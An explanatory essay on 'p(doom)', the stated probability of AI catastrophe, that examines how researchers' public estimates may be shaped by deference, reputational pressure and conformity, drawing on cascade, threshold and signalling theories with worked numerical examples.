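# Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe as social signals, and the pressure to conform to them

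## What a stated probability of doom says and leaves out

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People who work on preventing such an outcome often state the figure as a percentage, and since 2023 journalists and podcast hosts have asked scientists and company heads for their estimates. People state the number to express a belief, but listeners also use it to draw conclusions about them, such as which group they belong to and whether they deserve a hearing. This gives speakers a reason to state a higher or lower number than they believe. It is hard to establish how often they do so, partly because the question is so vague that two honest people with the same outlook can give very different answers.

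### A number for a belief

An insurer can use the records of earlier drivers to estimate that 2% of drivers will have an accident next year. Nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI, so p(doom) has to be a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom followed in a fifth of earlier cases. In betting terms, someone with a p(doom) of 20% should think one dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays five dollars if doom occurs. A person also cannot consistently give 20% to all AI catastrophes and 30% to extinction by AI, since extinction is one of the catastrophes.

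Weather forecasters can check their probabilities, because rain should fall on about one in five of the days to which they gave a 20% chance. No track record can show whether a stated p(doom) was sound or whether the speaker believed it, because it concerns a single event and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct.

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. A year later he used the term again to warn readers against taking their estimate from an organisation that raised money to avert the disaster. A LessWrong reader who later searched for the term found no uses between that second comment and a published conversation from late 2021. Many people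 now credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist in the field, with coining the term. Yudkowsky dislikes it, and the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint.

The term "p(doom)" reached general readers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining it as a question circulating in the technology industry. Nicole Levin, in *The doom scale*, describes it as small talk at San Francisco house parties.

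The number circulates most in the safety community, meaning the researchers, forum writers, funders and advocates who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, government institutes or non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, and many argue with one another on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The community has no formal membership, and many people with a public p(doom) are outside it or oppose it. People who use the expression probably hold higher estimates than those who never do.

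### One name for many questions

The estimates below run from almost nothing to almost certainty. The last column matters as much as the second.

| Who | Estimate | Date | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady Booch, software engineer | about 0% | December 2023 | Doom from AI, which he likened to all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
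| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | August 2025 | Doom in general, with at least 9% for extinction by 2050 |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | July 2023 | A catastrophic outcome, based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
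| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI safety researcher | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | 2024 | Catastrophe within the next hundred years |

Hubinger's figure is less than half of Amodei's, but this does not show that Hubinger worries less, because his figure covers only everyone dying soon. Things can also go really, really badly in many other ways and at a later date. Christiano's 46% is almost four times Buterin's 12%, but it includes many futures in which people survive. Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, which is about twice Buterin's 9% or more for extinction by 2050. Even these two figures do not cover quite the same event or the same years.

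First, a stated probability of doom leaves open which event the speaker means. Nathan Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, objects that the term covers both the death of every human and a future in which everyone lives very well but humanity misses nearly all of the value it could have created, for instance by never settling other planets. Two people may both say 30% when one fears mass killing and the other fears a slow loss of control in which nobody dies, and preventing these outcomes would require different measures. Conversely, one LessWrong contributor reports meeting people who think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but still put their p(doom) near zero because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand humans alive.

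Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), gives four readings of p(doom) that differ in time span or condition: AI kills us within 5 to 10 years; AI kills us within 80 to 200 years; we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in all areas); and we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Someone who doubts that present methods lead to AGI, but thinks AGI will be hard to control, can honestly give a tiny number to the first reading and a large one to the third.

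Speakers also seldom say whether their probability of doom accounts for safety work. It must if they are forecasting what will happen, but not if they are warning about what would happen if people did nothing to prevent the disaster.

An invented case shows how far these choices can move one person's answer. A researcher thinks there is a 75% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and sees no real danger from AI otherwise. If someone builds it and nobody has done any further safety work, she gives 40% to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. She expects the work to go on, though, and to halve that risk to 20%. In half of the catastrophes she imagines, humanity dies out, and two thirds of those extinctions come before 2050. She now takes three questions:

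- How likely is catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence and safety work stops today? Her answer is 40%.
- How likely is it that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity this century? 0.75 × 0.20 = 15%.
- How likely is it that AI causes human extinction before 2050? 0.15 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 5%.

She has not changed her mind between answers. One reporter could print 5% and another 40%, and both would have quoted her correctly, but someone who read both articles might well think she tells each audience what it wants to hear.

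Press reports in the spring of 2023 gave different figures for Paul Christiano's probability of doom. Noor Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quoted him from a podcast as giving 10 to 20% to an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. A headline in The Independent gave his figure as 50%. Six days before that headline, Christiano had published a breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reprints. He put an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by systems that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11% for deaths through a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The largest total in *Graphical Representations* is 46%, which adds the 22% for takeover,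 the 9% for these other deaths and another 15% for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. One reader, whose own number was 80 to 90%, replied that he had believed Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and that the two of them were less far apart than he had thought.

These figures all take into account the efforts people will make to avoid a takeover. When asked what would happen without any such effort, Christiano raised the 15% for human-built systems to about 50%, and to perhaps 80 or 90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. He added that "no effort" might not be a fully coherent assumption. He also told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new.

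### What the number is good for

Yudkowsky's complaint starts from the same gaps. He wants any estimate of doom to depend on which action people take, and he notes that people with identical numbers may have very different pictures of how AI works. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected that this question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and that it treats prevention as all or nothing when most policies only lower the risk. The post itself makes a more modest suggestion, that people at least separate the danger of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and techniques, from their forecast of what will happen. A commenter saw a problem with this too, since the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and a reader could easily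 mistake the first number for the second.

The best defence of p(doom) is the modest one that it reveals large disagreements. Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their number on his interview show Doom Debates, grants that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if all their answers fell between 10% and 90%, but more than a third fall outside that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark said above 90% and Ball said below 0.1%, and Shapira found that this gap accounted for most of their disagreement over policy. Words such as "high" can hide differences of that size, since a climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call a risk high when only one of them expects it to kill his children.

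A p(doom) stated without defining doom can distinguish people who think the chance of catastrophe is negligible from people who think catastrophe is likely. But it is too vague for the fine comparisons needed to detect that someone has stated a number ten or twenty points away from what they believe.

### What people believe and what they say

A person's private estimate is the probability he holds and would act on, for instance when he chooses a career or decides where to give money. His stated estimate is the one he gives to a particular audience, and it is the only one others can observe. The two can differ because of falsification, which means stating an estimate one does not hold because of how others will react. They can also differ for more ordinary reasons, such as rounding. Some people give a range, as Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, did in 2023 when he said 10 to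 90%. Others decline to answer, as Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, did when an interviewer asked him for a number. He had little confidence in any number he might give and thought that the habit of asking makes such figures seem more important than they are. His stated reason is sensible, and nothing in the exchange suggests he was being evasive.

A private estimate can be of two kinds. An independent impression rests on the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to what others think. (Christiano and some other writers instead use the second phrase for a forecast that counts the safety work people will do.) Hinton gave both at a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. His independent impression was above 50%, but his all-things-considered estimate was 10 to 20%, because other informed people were less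 worried and he took this as evidence that he might be wrong. Both answers were honest, and a newspaper could print either as "Hinton's p(doom)".

Deference of this kind is honest and often wise, but it makes the average of stated probabilities misleading. Suppose one researcher reaches 10% on her own and says so. A second reaches 50% on his own, hears the 10%, gives it equal weight and states 30%. An outsider who averages the two stated numbers gets 20% instead of 30%, the average of the two independent estimates, because the first researcher's opinion is counted twice. This must happen often in a community whose members read one another daily, so a cluster of similar estimates may reflect much less independent thinking than the number of speakers suggests.

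For these reasons, a difference between two stated probabilities, even from the same person, is not by itself evidence of dishonesty. The speaker may have answered two different questions, or given an independent impression one time and an all-things-considered estimate the next. The speaker may also have changed their mind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to above 80% in the two years to December 2023, a period with a good deal of news about AI. Suspicion is reasonable when someone, within a short time, gives different probabilities to audiences that favor different answers, and both probabilities are for the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. Public statements rarely meet all these criteria.

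Similar estimates are just as hard to interpret. Christiano gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, and another researcher who later published a breakdown gave 24%. The second researcher did not treat the similarity as confirmation, and guessed that explicit numbers in this field carry so little information that they easily come out alike. From the two percentages alone, a reader could not tell whether both researchers had reached similar estimates through their own reasoning, one had moved towards the other out of respect, or one had picked a figure that readers would accept.

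## How reputational cascades work, and how they differ from learning from others

Social scientists have separate theories of how people learn from one another and how they come to say what others will accept. In both, each person reacts to those who spoke earlier, and nearly everyone can end up saying the same thing on very little evidence. The theories differ in whether the speakers believe what they say.

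### Learning from those who spoke first

An informational cascade is a chain in which people sincerely adopt a view because others seem to hold it, and stop adding their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if nobody cares about fitting in. In one example, a paper is submitted to one journal after another. The second referee cannot judge its quality perfectly, so he reasonably thinks worse of it when he learns that another journal rejected it. The third referee learns of two rejections and is even more likely to reject it, although the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

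Their basic model can be restated as a question about risk. Suppose people take turns saying whether a new technology is dangerous, and at the outset it is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person has investigated alone and has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Everyone hears what earlier speakers said, but not what evidence they had.

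The first speaker has only her own signal, so she reports what it indicates. Suppose she calls the technology dangerous. If the second speaker's signal agrees, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he is back at even chances, in which case we assume he reports his own signal. Either way, listeners can infer both signals from the first two statements.

Now suppose the first two speakers both said "dangerous" and the third speaker's signal points to safety. A signal that is right 70% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 7 to 3. She has two signals for danger and one against, so the odds of danger are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a probability of 70%. She says "dangerous", although her own signal alone would have put the probability at 30%. She would have said the same if her signal had agreed with the others, so the fourth speaker learns nothing from her statement.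 He has the same two informative statements she had, so he and everyone after him also ignore their own signals, and a thousand people may call the technology dangerous based on only the first two signals.

The first two signals are both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and then everybody from the third speaker on repeats the error. They are both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the first two speakers disagree, their statements cancel, and the third speaker is in the same position as the first. If the group is large enough for a cascade to start eventually, it will be wrong in 9 out of 58 cases, or about 16%. If eleven people instead revealed their signals to each other, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority in a group of a hundred would almost never be wrong.

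People do worse than this in the original model, because Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a person who finds both answers equally likely flips a coin. The second speaker therefore sometimes repeats the first speaker's mistake even though his own signal was right. The first two statements are both wrong 19.5% of the time instead of 9%, and about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer.

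All of these people are honest, and each gives the best answer they can. The third speaker should believe that the danger is 70% likely. But the people after her lose out, because they would have gained from knowing what she found. The consensus is also fragile because it rests on little evidence. Suppose that fifty people have called the technology dangerous, and then a public test, also right 70% of the time, indicates that it is safe. If the next speaker's own signal also points to safety, she should put the danger at 50% and can break the cascade.

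People state P(doom) as a percentage, whereas speakers in this model answer yes or no. If the third speaker gave her probability, she would say 70% when her signal pointed to safety and 93% when it pointed to danger. Listeners could then work out what she had found, and the cascade would not start. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar comparison with a group whose members can see one another's signals. In that group, a long enough run of contrary signals will change the group's view.

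An informational cascade in the strict sense is more likely with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign an open letter on AI risk, than with stated probabilities. But stating probabilities helps prevent a cascade only if listeners know how each speaker arrived at their number. In practice, people round to familiar figures and seldom say whose opinions they have already taken into account.

### What a speaker weighs

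The idea of falsification comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who wrote about preferences. In his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he defines preference falsification as conveying to others a preference that differs from the one you would express without social pressure (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*).

In a later article with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Kuran used a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misstating what one believes about a risk. A researcher who thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is 40% but says 10% is falsifying knowledge, while one who publicly supports a ban on superintelligence that he privately opposes is falsifying a preference. A person can do one without the other, for example by being candid about the danger but hiding what he wants governments to do about it.

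According to The New Republic's review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a speaker in Kuran's theory weighs three things. Intrinsic utility is what he gains or loses from the outcome itself, such as the policy adopted. Reputational utility comes from how others treat him because of what he said. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of speaking his mind, which he gives up, with some discomfort, when he conceals what he thinks.

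Most people give little weight to policy outcomes when deciding what to say publicly, because one more voice will not change a government's policy. A junior researcher asked for her p(doom) at a conference weighs only her reputation against her wish to be candid. The head of an AI company may reasonably think his number will influence regulators, which gives him another reason to shade it up or down to suit his aims.

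In a review of the book, Rasmusen (1998) complained that Kuran mostly takes the three utilities as given, and found expressive utility problematic. The complaint matters for p(doom) because the theory can fit whatever number a researcher states without explaining why he stated it. If the number is unpopular, one can say that he values candour highly, and if it is popular, that he values his reputation more. The theory becomes testable only when something changes one of the three utilities and leaves the others alone, as a secret ballot does by removing the effect on reputation.

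There is better evidence that people will say things they do not believe. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments of around 1951, in which people had to say which of three lines matched the length of a fourth. The answer was obvious, but Asch had instructed the others in the room to give the same wrong one. Many subjects repeated it, though far fewer did so when one of the others broke ranks. Someone asked for a p(doom) may be among the people who will decide on his next grant, and so have more to lose by disagreeing than Asch's subjects, who were among strangers. But he also has a much better reason to think that the others know something he does not, because he cannot see the right answer as Asch's subjects could.

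People can feel pressure to conform even when no one is hostile. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, point out that people who go against a general opinion have to explain themselves at length, while those who go along with it do not. Some people conform just to be left alone. Others conform as what Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. For example, an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express concern in case the public later comes to see it as a disaster, though she then gives up the chance to be known as one of the first to judge the spill correctly.

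A speaker with several audiences may also misrepresent her opinion in opposite directions. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters. Both statements are insincere, so an observer who noticed the discrepancy would be wrong to take either as her real opinion.

Kuran and Sunstein use the word "falsification" without implying blame, and they think the practice often benefits society, for instance when an ignorant person goes along with the trained professionals at a meeting. The harm comes when people who know something keep it to themselves.

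### How the two cascades feed each other

In a reputational cascade, people express a view to keep others' approval, and each person who does so adds to the pressure on the next. Kuran and Sunstein describe how one might develop after a waste spill. A few journalists and politicians who hope to advance their careers denounce the company responsible. The first people to notice see a chance to look virtuous and join in. As the criticism grows louder, more people notice it and feel they should join too. The cascade ends when it has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation to join.

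Either kind of cascade requires people to differ in how sensitive they are to evidence or to disapproval. If everyone were equally sensitive, they would all respond at once. Kuran and Sunstein also exclude cases in which a single event alarms millions of people simultaneously and independently, because in a cascade some people's alarm has to cause other people's. A sudden change in what people say about AI, including the one in September 2026, therefore may not be a cascade.

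Real cases usually combine both kinds of cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The more often people hear that something is dangerous, the more plausible the danger seems, whether or not the speakers believe what they say.

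Kuran and Sunstein show how reputational pressure and learning from others connect, with an example of four residents of a neighbourhood that may be contaminated. A and B say that it is dangerous. C is unconvinced but agrees with them, because he does not want to seem stupid or callous. D then arrives, finds that everyone who has spoken seems alarmed, and becomes alarmed herself. Her alarm is sincere, but she would have felt safe if she had known of C's doubts, which he hid to protect his reputation.

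The neighbourhood is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. The city built a school and more than 200 houses in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and the local press began to report that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but reported that the levels were not threatening.

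Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories that June and took a petition door to door. In August the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and recommended moving pregnant women and children under two. The other residents asked why they should be safe if the infants were not. Within weeks President Carter declared an emergency and the state agreed to move 239 families. Governor Hugh Carey was running for re-election, and residents shouted at him that he was murdering their children.

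Some scientists soon signalled that the danger was exaggerated, and Carey toned down his statements. By early 1979, however, new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illnesses. Other scientists discredited these studies two years later, but in the meantime anyone who questioned them risked being treated as an accessory to a cover-up. In 1980 somebody leaked a study of chromosome damage to the press before the EPA's reviewers had seen it. Carey appointed an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings made no noticeable difference. In May, residents held two EPA officials hostage. Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families the next day, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites across the country.

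The informational part is easy to recognise at Love Canal. Few residents could interpret a table of blood counts, so most relied on their neighbours and the newspapers. The evidence for the reputational part is weaker. Kuran and Sunstein say that falsification was plainly present, but they document the pressure on doubters much better than anyone's private doubts. Officials would have signed the same orders whether they were frightened or only pretending to be. The evidence is better for the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, where Kuran and Sunstein report indications that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible but pretended to take the idea seriously because a denial would have seemed callous.

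Kuran and Sunstein's judgement that Love Canal posed little danger rests on their reading of the health evidence in 1999. They tell readers who disagree to blame the example and not the theory. This is fair, because a cascade can also spread a true alarm, or hide a real danger that people are embarrassed to mention. They count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of availability cascades. If someone proved that high estimates of AI risk had spread by a cascade, the number of people who held them would be poor evidence for them, but this wouldn't show that the estimates were too high.

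Kuran and Sunstein add that each availability cascade comes with an "unavailability cascade", in which the opposing arguments gradually disappear from public discussion. At first, people with doubts keep quiet. People who join later never hear those doubts and so never come to share them. A community can therefore begin with people misrepresenting their beliefs and end in sincere agreement, when even fully honest answers would match what people say in public.

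### When one person's silence keeps others silent

Kuran and Sunstein imagine a Love Canal resident who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting. She meets fewer and fewer people who agree with her, begins to wonder what she has missed, and eventually crosses her "threshold of resistance" and joins her neighbours. Sociologists had already worked out how such thresholds combine across a group.

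*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before she does it too. At that point, the benefits to her begin to exceed the costs. The paper's main example is a riot, in which each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

Suppose ten researchers all privately think that AI will probably cause human extinction, but none has said so yet. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if no one else has. Another has a threshold of 1 and will speak once she has heard one other person, a third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 9. The first researcher speaks, which prompts the second, and hearing both of them prompts the third. This continues until all ten have spoken.

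The outcome changes if the researcher with a threshold of 1 is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead. The first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so nobody follows. An outsider would conclude that the first group was in despair and that the second contained one eccentric, although all twenty people believe the same thing.

Granovetter calculates the result from the distribution of thresholds. Let F(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or less. If k people have spoken, F(k) will have spoken after the next round, and the process stops when F(k) = k. In the first group F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(9) = 10, so everyone speaks. In the second group F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken, even though the average threshold is only 4.6, compared with 4.5 in the first group. Macy and Evtushenko,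 in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

Kuran applied the same reasoning to governments in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argued that people who dislike their rulers tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight growth in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. He used the idea again in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even their participants, who had each helped to mislead the others about how many people wanted change.

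This explains well why such events are hard to foresee, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Nobody can list everyone's thresholds in advance, and afterwards one can always find a set of thresholds that would have produced what happened, whether that was a revolution or ten more years of silence.

We also can't infer a person's motive from their threshold. Granovetter's applications include strikes, where a worker waits for others because it is dangerous to be one of only a few strikers, and rumours, where a person may need to hear a story from several people before believing it. A researcher who gives a high p(doom) only after three respected colleagues have done so may have feared ridicule, or she may have taken their estimates as good evidence, and the order in which people speak would be the same either way.

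### From speaking out to stating a number

Granovetter's model covers choices between two options, such as speaking and keeping quiet. Someone who states a p(doom) can also compromise, by saying 35% when he believes 60%. Kuran and Sunstein allow for this. They say falsification comes in degrees, and that presenting intense fear as mild concern is a weak form of it. The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate this kind of compromise.

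Let p be the speaker's private estimate, r the estimate he states, and n the norm, meaning the number that his audience would find most acceptable. Suppose that his discomfort at misstating his belief grows with the square of the distance between r and p. His loss of reputation grows with the square of the distance between r and n, and λ is the weight he puts on reputation compared with candour. He picks the r that makes the total cost as small as possible:

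(r − p)² + λ(r − n)²

The total is smallest where (r − p) + λ(r − n) = 0, which gives

r = (p + λn) / (1 + λ).

With a private estimate of 60%, a norm of 10% and λ = 1, a speaker says (60 + 10)/2 = 35%. If he doesn't care about his reputation, λ is 0 and he says 60%. If λ is 4, he says 20%. The model includes two of the three things a speaker weighs in Kuran's theory. It leaves out the third, the outcome, because it assumes that one person's number will not change it.

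Squaring the distances is also an important assumption. It makes the penalty for a small departure from the truth almost zero, so everyone who cares at all about their reputation shades their answer a little. If both penalties instead grew in proportion to the distance, the same speaker would say exactly 60% whenever λ was below 1 and exactly 10% whenever it was above 1. Falsification might therefore mean slight shading by many people or complete conformity by a few.

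The effect of conformity also depends on where the norm comes from. Suppose first that people conform to the average of what their own group says. If everyone has the same λ, averaging the formula over the group gives r̄ = (p̄ + λr̄)/(1 + λ), where r̄ is the average stated estimate and p̄ the average private one. This simplifies to r̄ = p̄, so conformity leaves the average unchanged but shrinks each person's distance from it to 1/(1 + λ) of what it was.

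The table shows what happens to five people whose private estimates are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, with λ = 1 for everyone who feels the pressure.

| Pressure on the speakers | Stated estimates (%) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 10, 20, 40, 75 | 30 | 20 |
| To be near the group's average | 17.5, 20, 25, 35, 52.5 | 30 | 25 |
| To be near an outside norm of 10% | 7.5, 10, 15, 25, 42.5 | 20 | 15 |
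| Not to be above the group's average | 5, 10, 20, 31.6, 49.1 | 23.1 | 20 |
| Not to be below the group's average | 21.4, 23.9, 28.9, 40, 75 | 37.9 | 28.9 |

When the five conform to their own average, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 70 points to 35. An outsider would get the group's average right but would think its members agree much more than they do. He would also get the median wrong, because the one very high estimate pulls the average above the median and the others then move towards the average. Surveys often report medians, so conformity could change a published result even when it leaves the average unchanged.

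The average moves only if the pressure to conform is lopsided, and an outside norm could make it so. If the five want to look sensible to officials who think a serious person would say about 10% at most, their average falls from 30% to 20%.

A one-sided penalty has a similar effect. Suppose colleagues laugh only at people whose numbers are above the group's average. The two most worried people lower their numbers, which lowers the average and leaves them exposed again, so they lower their numbers further. The average settles at about 23%. If colleagues instead disapprove of low numbers, the three least worried people raise theirs and the average settles at about 38%. The private estimates are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the theory alone whether public numbers are too low or too high, because that depends on which answers people get punished for.

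The average can also move because people differ in how much they care about their reputations. If the person at 75% doesn't care about his and the other four do, he stays at 75% while they move towards a group average that includes him, and that average ends up at 37.5%. The people who care least about approval have the most influence on what the group appears to believe, and they may not be the best informed.

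### Why honest averaging gives the same number

The formula also describes a person who does not care about her reputation. Suppose a researcher has an independent impression of 60% and learns that her peers' average is 10%. She thinks their average is as likely to be right as she is, so she gives the two figures equal weight and arrives at (60 + 10)/2 = 35%. Here λ is the weight she gives to her peers' judgement compared with her own. Hinton did something like this openly when he deferred to informed people who were less worried than he was.

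Both researchers say 35%, but the one who defers would act on 35% and the one who falsifies would act on 60%. That difference could greatly affect whether they change careers or support a costly law.

Many people presumably do some of each. Let δ be the weight a person gives to her peers' judgement when she forms her private estimate, and λ the weight she then gives to her reputation when she states it. If her peers' average is also the norm, she ends up 1/((1 + δ)(1 + λ)) as far from it as her independent impression was. Three people who all begin at 60%, with peers at 10%, can then say 35% for different reasons:

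- The first defers with δ = 1 and reports the result honestly. Her private estimate is 35%.
- The second does not defer at all and shades with λ = 1. His private estimate is 60%.
- The third does both, with δ and λ each about 0.41. Her private estimate is about 45%.

Even an observer who knew their independent impressions and their peers' average could work out only the combined effect, which is the same for all three. The observer could not tell how much of it was deference and how much was fear.

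Shading would do little harm if listeners could correct for it. If a speaker stated 35%, a listener who knew that the speaker had λ = 1 and faced a norm of 10% could calculate the private estimate as 2 × 35 − 10 = 60%. But listeners do not know λ, and Kuran and Sunstein observe that even people who realise that public statements are partly feigned may correct for this too little.

The mistake then passes to people who are entirely sincere. Suppose a newcomer with an independent impression of 60% hears the five people in the table and gives their average the same weight as her own view. If they speak candidly, she hears an average of 30% and arrives at 45%. If they have shaded their answers towards the outside norm, she hears an average of 20% and arrives at 40%. Their shading has lowered her private estimate by five percentage points. She is in the same position as D at Love Canal, and the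 next newcomer will count her 40% as one more honest opinion.

Candid people can also produce a misleading consensus. If the five state their private estimates and each then moves halfway to the group's average, the gap between the highest and the lowest falls from 70 points to less than 9 after three rounds. They all now sincerely give estimates close to 30%, although they have learned nothing new about AI.

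Deference and falsification respond to different things. A researcher who has moved to 35% out of respect for her peers' judgment has no reason to give another number when she answers anonymously or talks to people who expect 60%. A researcher who says 35% for the sake of his reputation does have a reason, and he should also change his number when the norm changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

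## The number as a marker of membership and seriousness

A researcher has reason to shade his p(doom) to protect his reputation only if listeners judge him by it. Economists have worked out when an audience can learn something about a person from what he does or says. Their results are hard to apply to p(doom), because anyone can state any percentage with equal ease, but some audiences penalize people for stating certain ones.

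### Signals that cost something

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell good applicants from weaker ones. A weaker applicant will produce 1 unit of value and a good one 2. Each unit of schooling costs a weaker applicant 1 and a good one 0.5, counting effort and boredom as well as fees. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the schooling, so he takes the 1 instead. A good applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the schooling. The employer finds that the workers with more schooling are more productive, although in this example the schooling taught them nothing useful.

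Schooling works as a signal here because it is easier for the people the employer wants. If it were equally hard for everyone, good and weak applicants would make the same choice and he would learn nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups as well as 1.5 does, and the employer's experience will confirm whichever one he started with.

A stated p(doom) is not a reliable signal of expertise, because someone who first heard the question a minute ago can say "40%" as easily as someone who has studied AI for ten years. A detailed breakdown like Christiano's is better evidence that someone has thought about the matter, because someone who hasn't would find it much harder to write.

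An unpopular number can hurt a speaker's reputation, however, and it hurts some speakers more than others. Suppose anyone who says 50% gains 2 units of approval from the safety community. A professor whose colleagues find the idea silly would lose 3 units of their esteem, while a woman who works at a safety non-profit and has most of her friends there would lose only 1. She therefore says 50% and he doesn't, even if both privately believe 30%. Listeners can then infer from a 50% which circle the speaker moves in, but not what the speaker knows or believes. Ridicule from outsiders makes the number a better marker of membership, because it deters people who have a reputation to lose elsewhere.

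Discomfort with lying also discourages people from stating a probability they don't believe. A high number is good evidence of real worry if most speakers hate to misstate their beliefs and gain little by it, but if the gains are large, it is mainly evidence of which group the speaker hopes will accept them.

### Talk that costs nothing

A statement that takes no effort to make can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) gave the example of Sally, who tells a firm whether her ability is high or low. In one case, a hard job would overwhelm her if her ability were low, and an easy job would bore her if it were high. She then has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her. In another case, the hard job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm should ignore what she says.

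Farrell and Rabin also describe an intermediate case, from a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate a little. The listener can't correct for this by subtracting the usual exaggeration, because the speaker would then add more. The speaker can still credibly convey broad categories if the next category up would be too large an exaggeration to tempt her.

An example with invented numbers shows how broad the categories can become. An advocate's private p(doom) is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and lawmakers know she wants them to act on a figure 10 points higher. She can then credibly tell them only whether her estimate is below or above 30%. They take "low" to mean 15% and "high" to mean 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If her estimate is 25%, she wants them to assume 35%. "High" would overshoot this by 30 points and "low" would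 undershoot it by only 20, so she truthfully says "low". If she wanted to add 25 points or more, lawmakers could learn nothing from her.

In this model, small differences between speakers would stay hidden even if everyone defined doom the same way. The model assumes that speakers lie whenever it benefits them, though Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

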